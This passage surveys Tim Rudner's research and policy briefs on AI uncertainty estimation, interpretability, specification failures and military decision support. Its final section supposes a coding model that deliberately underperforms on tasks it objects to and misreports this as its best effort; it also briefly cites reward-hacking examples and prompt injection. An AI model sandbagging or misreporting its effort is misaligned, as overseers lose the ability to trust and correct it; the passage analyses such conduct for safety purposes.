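Fitting a temperature for each token is more flexible, but Lamb and colleagues found that it overfits to filler words, which a single temperature can't do. A single temperature also improved calibration on the two datasets where the models had to answer from memory and were initially badly calibrated. But the fitting and test questions came from the same datasets, so these results don't show whether the fitted temperature would suit a different kind of question. The method also needs short answers that are clearly right or wrong.

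### Long answers, and errors that repeat

Grouping by meaning works poorly for long answers, because two 500-word biographies of the same person will almost never imply each other. Checking them claim by claim is slow. In the tests in *Embedding Trust* (Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner, 2025), a typical set of ten responses contained over 600 distinct claims, so comparing every claim with every response would have taken 6,000 calls to a language model for one topic.

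Their alternative is to sample several responses and use an embedding model to turn each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Responses that agree should point in similar directions. The method puts the cosine similarity of every pair into a matrix, scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues λ add up to one, and computes

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i}{\log N}$$

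for *N* responses. The score is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles. With two responses, a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.29 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.81. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this semantic isotropy. Scoring 20 responses took 1.8 seconds, against 302 seconds for LUQ, the strongest earlier method for long text.

To test the score, Bhardwaj and colleagues had a language model check the responses against Wikipedia, then measured how much of the variation in factual accuracy across topics each method explained. On biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic isotropy explained 45% with one small embedding model, LUQ 38% and semantic entropy 16%. On general trivia topics, the figures were 27%, 3% and 3%. Semantic isotropy's performance varied with the embedding model, although Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the method as robust to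 that choice. With one of the larger embedding models, it explained none of the variation on the trivia topics, while the plain token probabilities explained 9%. The score may be useful for deciding which answers to check first, but it leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

A more basic problem is that every method that compares repeated samples detects errors only if the errors differ from one another. If a model has wrongly learned that the answer is Lyon and gives that answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero and its responses have nearly the same embedding. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their score is uninformative about such errors. They also found that the signal weakens when a model makes things up in a uniform style, as GPT-4.1 Mini did on the trivia topics.

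Repeated samples come from one network with one set of parameters. A Bayesian neural network would also compare answers from other networks that fit the training data, and some of those might answer Paris. But if the training data repeat the mistake, all the networks may answer Lyon.

### Putting doubt into words

Semantic entropy and semantic isotropy measure uncertainty, but a chatbot's user sees only the text. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, studied whether models express the uncertainty they have. They split each response into assertions *A* and compare how decisively the model states each one with how confident the model is in it:

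$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

Another language model rates decisiveness from 0 to 1. Confidence is how much 20 further responses to the same question agree with the answer. If 70% of those responses agree on Paris, stating "Paris" flatly scores 0.7, and a hedge that readers take to mean 70% scores 1. The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that states everything flatly gets about 0.5.

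Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on ten datasets. They often answered without hedging even when their answers to the same question varied. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best prompt chosen for each dataset. Two existing techniques for matching confidence to accuracy lowered scores sharply. On one dataset, GPT-4o-Mini's score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one technique and 0.21 with the other. A system can therefore have well-calibrated numbers and still mislead people with its wording.

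In MetaFaith, a language model writes a prompt that describes the chatbot as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedged language. This raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instructions, with little loss of accuracy. Human judges preferred the results to those of a simple request 83% of the time. Much of the benefit comes from the examples of hedging. On the same dataset, the examples alone raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to about 0.69, and the full prompt raised it to 0.75.

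The decisiveness ratings are only a rough guide to how people read the text, since their correlation with human ratings was about 0.67. A model that always answers Lyon without hedging also gets a perfect score for faithfulness, even if the answer is false.

### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to look for uncertainty in the model's internal activity. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce its confidence in that answer. They had each model attempt each question 32 times, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the share of correct answers from the activity in the model's last layer.

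They then interfered with the model to see whether its answer and the probe's confidence changed together. In one experiment, they erased the name in a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and restored the original activity one location at a time. If restoring a location made the probability of the right answer recover halfway, the probe's confidence should also recover halfway. In the other experiments, they switched off layers one at a time or in random groups.

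Across eight models and five datasets, mostly of factual questions, the answer and the confidence largely responded to the same interventions. In one exception, a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the probe more confident but the right answer less likely. Teplica and colleagues excluded questions that the model got confidently wrong from the restoration experiment because there was no correct answer to restore, though these are the cases where a warning would matter most. If a model does use the same machinery to recall a fact and to judge whether it knows it, a fault in that machinery could impair both.

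Once trained, probes need only one run of the model, but they often fail on questions unlike their training data. *U-Space* (2026) continues this work by deriving an uncertainty score for every token from the model's internal state, which shows where in a chain of reasoning the uncertainty arises. It also draws attention to answer length as a confounder. Length can be strongly associated with both uncertainty estimates and correctness, so a method that seems to detect uncertainty may partly be detecting long answers.

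### A guarantee about new text

All of these results are measurements on particular test sets. Rudner has also worked on a mathematical guarantee, though about average performance and not about single answers. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out to prove that language models do more than memorize their training text. Their argument is about compression. If a short computer file can describe a model completely, the model has no room to store a huge body of text, so if it predicts that text well, it must have picked up patterns that also hold in new text. With probability at least 1 − δ,

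$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(\delta\,P(h)\right)}{2m}}$$

Here *R*(*h*) is the model's average error on new documents, *R̂*(*h*) is its average error on the *m* training documents, and Δ is the range of possible errors. *P*(*h*) is a prior that favors models with short descriptions. For a model that takes up *C* bits, −log *P*(*h*) is at most *C* log 2 + 2 log *C*.

Suppose there are eight million documents, δ is 5% and the error is a rate between 0 and 1. For a model with 124 million parameters at 16 bits each, the square-root term would be about 9.3, which would make the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. For a model compressed to one million bits, the term would be 0.21, small enough for the bound to be informative. Lotfi and colleagues reached the necessary compression by training only a small set of numbers that determine the changes to a randomly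 initialized network. They also mixed a little random guessing into the predictions, because otherwise the usual measure of error for language models has no upper limit.

For a compressed version of GPT-2 small, they proved that the correct next token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses at most 58.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% for random guessing. Larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had slightly better bounds on the usual measure of error. But the guarantee applies only to the compressed models, which often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the original GPT-2 small was uninformative. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) removed much of this weakness by treating tokens instead of documents as data points, which allows far milder compression. They obtained informative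 bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, including models that people use in practice.

The 2023 bound assumes that the documents are independent draws from one source, and *R*(*h*) is the average error on further draws from that source. The bound therefore covers unseen text from the same source, but not distribution shift. A model trained on American web pages could satisfy it and still do badly on Indian medical records. *R*(*h*) also measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the text is true, so a model can score well by predicting a common falsehood.

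AI agents make the missing cases harder to avoid, because they act over many steps in environments that their own actions change. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, completes 67% of such tasks, but at 95% it completes only 36%. Overestimating the agent's accuracy by three points would hardly matter for a single answer, but over 20 steps it makes the predicted success rate nearly double the real one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluates agents for consistency, predictability and robustness as well as accuracy. Its research agenda still includes how to define reliability, maintain it over long tasks and under distribution shift, and monitor agents while they work.

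## What he tells policymakers and military commanders

Rudner's five briefs with Toner came out over more than three years, but they read as one argument. It begins in the overview that CSET published in March 2021, which compares machine learning with older engineering. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, lets engineers validate an aircraft and guarantee that it has an extremely low chance of failure. Nobody can yet do the same for machine learning systems, so deploying one often means accepting that an unforeseen situation may make it fail.

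The overview divides safety problems into three classes: robustness, assurance and specification. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can analyze and understand it. Specification means that it does what its designer intended. The grouping is older than the overview. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) credits it to Ortega and Maini (2018) and illustrates it with a robot vacuum. If the vacuum breaks a vase because it has never encountered a fragile object, that is a robustness problem. If it punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt again, that is a specification problem. In that paper's version, assurance also covers whether people can safely turn the vacuum off.

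### Small changes that fool a classifier

The second brief, also published by CSET in March 2021, is about robustness. A network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably handle color pictures, but it can't recognize a fish if it has never seen one. People could guess both results in advance, but they can't always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a network. This makes adversarial examples possible, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake.

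In the best-known case, which Predictive Analytics World recounts, Ian Goodfellow's team added a small amount of carefully calculated noise to a photograph that a network had correctly labeled as a panda. People couldn't see the difference, but the network confidently labeled the altered photograph a gibbon.

A simplified calculation shows how so little noise can do this. Suppose a photograph consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a network multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results into a raw score. Random changes of 0.007 to every number mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes all push the score the same way and shift it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. After the softmax step, that shift multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong category by about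 36,000, so the attack corrupts the confidence figure as well as the answer.

Researchers feared that someone would crash a self-driving car by subtly altering a stop sign, but according to Predictive Analytics World this never happened outside the laboratory. AI agents have given adversarial attacks new importance. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) classifies prompt injection as an adversarial attack. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read.

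### Explanations that few people test on users

In the third brief, Rudner and Toner treat interpretability as a means to assurance. They point out that laws and institutions often assume someone can explain a decision, whether to a job candidate suing for discrimination or to a court-martial. Engineers can explain what an older autopilot did by tracing which rule triggered which action. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling is also easy to explain, because each variable has its own parameter.

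Rudner and Toner write that a much larger parameter for age than for schooling would mean that the model treats age as more important. That holds only if the two variables vary by similar amounts, so even the simplest model takes some care to interpret. If each year of schooling adds $2,000 to the prediction and each year of age adds $1,000, schooling has the larger parameter. But a ten-year gap in schooling changes the prediction by $20,000, while a forty-year gap in age changes it by $40,000.

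Deep networks are much harder to interpret. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for them, because researchers can inspect every parameter and understand the arithmetic. But it is difficult to connect millions of numbers to a question such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result, help a little. One map shows that a network identifies a sailboat partly by the ocean around it, but it doesn't show what would have led to a different answer. Rudner and Toner advised using simpler, inherently interpretable models whenever possible. A bank can use one to score loans, but nobody has a simple model that can do a chatbot's job.

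Rudner returned to the subject in a 2025 CSET study with Mina Narayanan and Christian Schoeberl. The study reviews research papers on recommendation systems that explain their suggestions, and it separates tests of correctness from tests of effectiveness. Correctness tests check whether researchers built a system to their own specifications, while effectiveness tests check whether it works as intended in the real world. Suppose a shop's website recommends a stove "because you bought a tent." A correctness test might check whether the tent purchase affected the recommendation, and an effectiveness test might check whether customers choose better with the explanation than without it.

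The team found five approaches to evaluation, and papers often combined them. Werner (2025), in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards*, reports that 88% of the papers used case studies and 63% compared systems with one another. Only 19% surveyed users and 4% ran operational evaluations, the two approaches that measure whether explanations help people decide. The fifth was parameter tuning. The review covers only one type of AI system, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own literature study similarly found that most explainable AI systems lack human validation.

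Rudner and his co-authors advise policymakers to invest in standards for safety evaluations and in people who can judge those evaluations. Otherwise, developers could satisfy a law that requires explainable AI and still not help any user. Much of Rudner's technical work also doesn't show whether users benefit. His eye-scan benchmark refers uncertain cases to an imaginary doctor, so it tests the uncertainty estimates but can't show whether real doctors would make better decisions with them.

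### When the objective is wrong

A system can also be reliable and easy to understand but pursue the wrong goal. In the December 2021 brief, Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula used to represent that goal, perhaps with penalties for slowness and for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

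In a boat-racing game, a program learned to drive its boat in endless loops around a harbor, repeatedly setting it on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Engineers usually notice such failures before deployment. Rudner and Toner are more concerned about failures that appear only after a long time or among many users. They cite social media platforms that tried to maximize engagement and ended up recommending extremist content to some users.

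Another of their examples is a tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had hired. The tool learned to favor applicants who resembled past employees, and gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain." Uncertainty estimates would not have exposed the problem, because calibration compares predictions with labels, and the problem was in the labels. A tool that predicted with perfect calibration whether Amazon's past recruiters would have hired each applicant would still have rated women lower.

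Rudner and Toner also describe inverse reward design, a method that makes a system uncertain about its objective. The system treats the objective it was given as evidence of what its designers want, not as a complete description. For example, a robot could save one point's worth of time by crossing a type of ground that its designers never considered, and its objective includes no penalty for doing so. An ordinary robot would cross, but one that sees a 10% chance that the designers would have wanted a 50-point penalty expects to lose five points to gain one, so it goes around. The method produced more cautious behavior in experiments, but like the other remedies they discuss, it isn't guaranteed to work.

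Rudner and Toner suggest that policymakers ask of any proposed use of machine learning what objective the system has and what perverse behavior optimizing it could encourage. They concluded that until methods of conveying complex objectives improved significantly, machine learning would suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings." ChatGPT came out eleven months later, and developers applied machine learning in broad, loosely defined settings instead. Learning from human feedback, which Rudner and Toner had explained using an experiment with a backflipping simulated robot, became a standard part of training chatbots.

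### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

The fifth brief, from June 2024, addresses what to do about systems that people use for almost everything. Rudner and Toner consider warnings especially useful for these, since they are very likely to meet situations that nobody tested. They compare four ways of producing such warnings:

| Approach | How it works | What it offers | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
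| Deterministic methods | Train a model to be uncertain about chosen examples | High accuracy on familiar data, and doubt about data like the examples | No set of examples covers everything the model may meet |
| Ensembles | Train several models and measure their disagreement | Often good estimates in practice | Training is expensive, and the models can share a mistake |
| Conformal prediction | Put a range around each prediction, based on past errors | A guarantee of how often the range contains the truth | The standard guarantee fails under distribution shift, often unnoticed |
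| Bayesian inference | Average over possible models, weighted by their posterior probability | An accurate account of the model's uncertainty, if the calculation is exact | Neural networks require approximations, which lose the guarantee |

The objection to deterministic methods applies to much of Rudner's own research. His simpler function-space method trains a single network to make uncertain predictions at context points, so it is deterministic by the brief's definition. His Bayesian version also depends on context points that someone has to choose.

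Rudner and Toner think ensembles may be good enough for some uses, but not where a user must be able to trust the system to detect when it is likely to fail.

Conformal prediction gets its guarantee from counting. Suppose a temperature forecaster sorts 99 past errors by size. If tomorrow comes from the same source as those days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th smallest past error. If that past error was 3°F, a forecast of 85°F becomes a range of 82°F to 88°F. Even without distribution shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all days. If one day in five is stormy, a method can reach 95% with ranges that contain the actual temperature on every calm day but on only 75% of stormy days.

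Rudner and Toner say that exact Bayesian inference is "guaranteed to provide an accurate representation of a model's predictive uncertainty." This is true only of the uncertainty that follows from the model's assumptions, but a policymaker could easily take it as a guarantee about the world. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, exact inference from a uniform prior puts a coin's chance of heads at 70%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. If someone then swaps in a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, the model still predicts a 70% chance of heads on the next flip, with almost no reducible uncertainty, because it assumes that there is only one coin. A model that allowed for swaps would do better, but its designer would have to anticipate them.

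Rudner and Toner say that purpose-built methods improve uncertainty estimates in most settings and can add a layer of safety, but they don't present any of the four approaches as a complete solution. In the eye-scan results, most estimates transferred poorly from the US to India, which suggests that these benefits may be limited to familiar kinds of data. Rudner and Toner also ask designers to allow for the possibility that a confident model is wrong, and to consider how interfaces and training affect what people do with the estimates.

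### Advice for commanders

The 2021 overview had set aside how to train operators and fit AI into existing organizations. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), which Rudner co-wrote with Probasco, Burtell and Toner, makes these questions central. It concerns decision support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a human then makes. Vendors and governments have proposed them for many tasks, including mapping enemy forces, selecting artillery targets and forecasting political unrest. All four authors returned to the subject in a CSET brief in April 2025.

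Probasco and colleagues ask commanders to consider a system's scope, its data and how people will work with it. To show why scope matters, they print overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany from *Multi3Net*, a 2019 paper by Rudner and others on finding flooded buildings by combining satellite images from different sensors, at different resolutions and from different times. The three landscapes look so different that a model trained on Houston might not work in the other two places. Probasco and colleagues use the images only to illustrate this problem, called distribution shift, and don't report how accurate a model trained on Houston would be elsewhere.

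They are also wary of products that use a language model as an all-purpose "battle buddy," which might identify enemy units, propose a plan and send commands to a drone. Operators can ask such a product for anything, so they will probably ask it to do things that nobody has tested.

Some uncertainty will remain no matter how good the system is. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement about AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment" and respond that the next flip of a coin remains unpredictable. They suggest that asking where an enemy will move is like asking what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors.

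However, which uncertainty looks irreducible depends on the model. Suppose an opponent strictly alternates between rock and paper. A model that treats every move as independent gives each a 50% chance, and after 1,000 moves it classes nearly all the remaining uncertainty as irreducible. Anyone who looked at the order of the moves could predict the next one. A commander therefore shouldn't take a system's estimate of irreducible uncertainty as proof that better intelligence wouldn't help. An enemy can also change its habits once it realizes someone is predicting them.

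Data on such questions are often scarce. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of past cases, but there have been hundreds of uprisings at most. Probasco and colleagues recommend telling a commander that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than that there is a 90% chance of an uprising. This is better, but it omits the number of cases. Nine cases out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%, while 90 out of 100 narrow the range to about 83% to 94%.

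The people using a system can also undo its safeguards. Operators may trust a machine over their own judgment, and Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that false explanations can make users more likely to accept bad recommendations. Organizations may also cut the time for review. The paper cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. According to the magazine, extensive oversight before October 2023 gave way to a policy under which "we put everything into automated systems."

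This is a serious problem for selective prediction, which needs people with time to examine the cases a model refers to them. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and refers 20% of them, reviewing each referral for 20 minutes takes about 67 hours, which is more than eight people can do in an eight-hour day. A commander without enough reviewers can raise the referral threshold until no cases are referred, even if the uncertainty estimates are excellent.

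All five of the paper's recommendations concern people:

1. Commanders should set criteria for when to use a system, based on context and risk, and be ready to withdraw it.
2. Operators should train and qualify, with rigorous exams for systems involved in lethal decisions.
3. Leaders should certify whole units and reassess them often, because conditions keep changing.
4. Units should have an AI safety officer, much as many already have one for weapons.
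5. Militaries should document incidents and publish some of the reports, which might also keep a rival from mistaking a malfunction for an attack.

These measures are sensible, but they mostly depend on commanders, who face the same pressure for speed that the paper describes as a risk. Probasco and colleagues don't think the weaknesses are necessarily a reason to avoid such systems altogether. The paper gives evidence for a binding limit on AI in target selection but doesn't propose one.

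### Reliability as a foundation for safety

The recommendations Rudner has co-signed concern evaluation standards, trained people and incident reports. They don't commit him to a position on catastrophic risk from AI or how strictly governments should regulate AI companies. He has been more definite about reliability. In the 2024 brief, he and Toner expect research on uncertainty to play "a crucial role" in making language models safer.

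*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes robustness as "often necessary but not sufficient for safety." An agent with a good objective can still cause harm if a tool fails or its observations are noisy, and greater reliability may make an agent with a bad objective more damaging. The survey lists scalable oversight as a separate problem because people can't reliably evaluate what an agent does over a long task. Rudner and Toner make a similar point about specification, conceding that a system that does exactly what its designer wants can still cause harm if the designer is malicious or careless.

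A model that knowingly underperforms would be harder to place in their three classes. Suppose a coding model can complete 60 of 100 tasks but objects to their purpose. It completes only 40 and presents them as its best effort, rather than refusing openly.

The outcome is a specification problem, since the developer wanted the model's best work. But in 2021 Rudner and Toner expected misspecified systems to "carry out their instructions exactly as given," which this model would not do. It is also an assurance problem if the operators can't tell that the model is holding back. Ortega and Maini's broader definition of assurance fits better, because it includes keeping control of a system as well as understanding it.

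The classes can therefore include this case, but uncertainty estimates would do little to detect it. A program trained on the model's record could give each task a calibrated 40% chance of success, but nobody could tell from that number whether the model was unable to do the work or was holding back. Comparing repeated answers wouldn't help if the model held back in the same way every time. A developer might learn more by giving the model matched tasks under two descriptions of their purpose and comparing the results, which doesn't require a confidence score.
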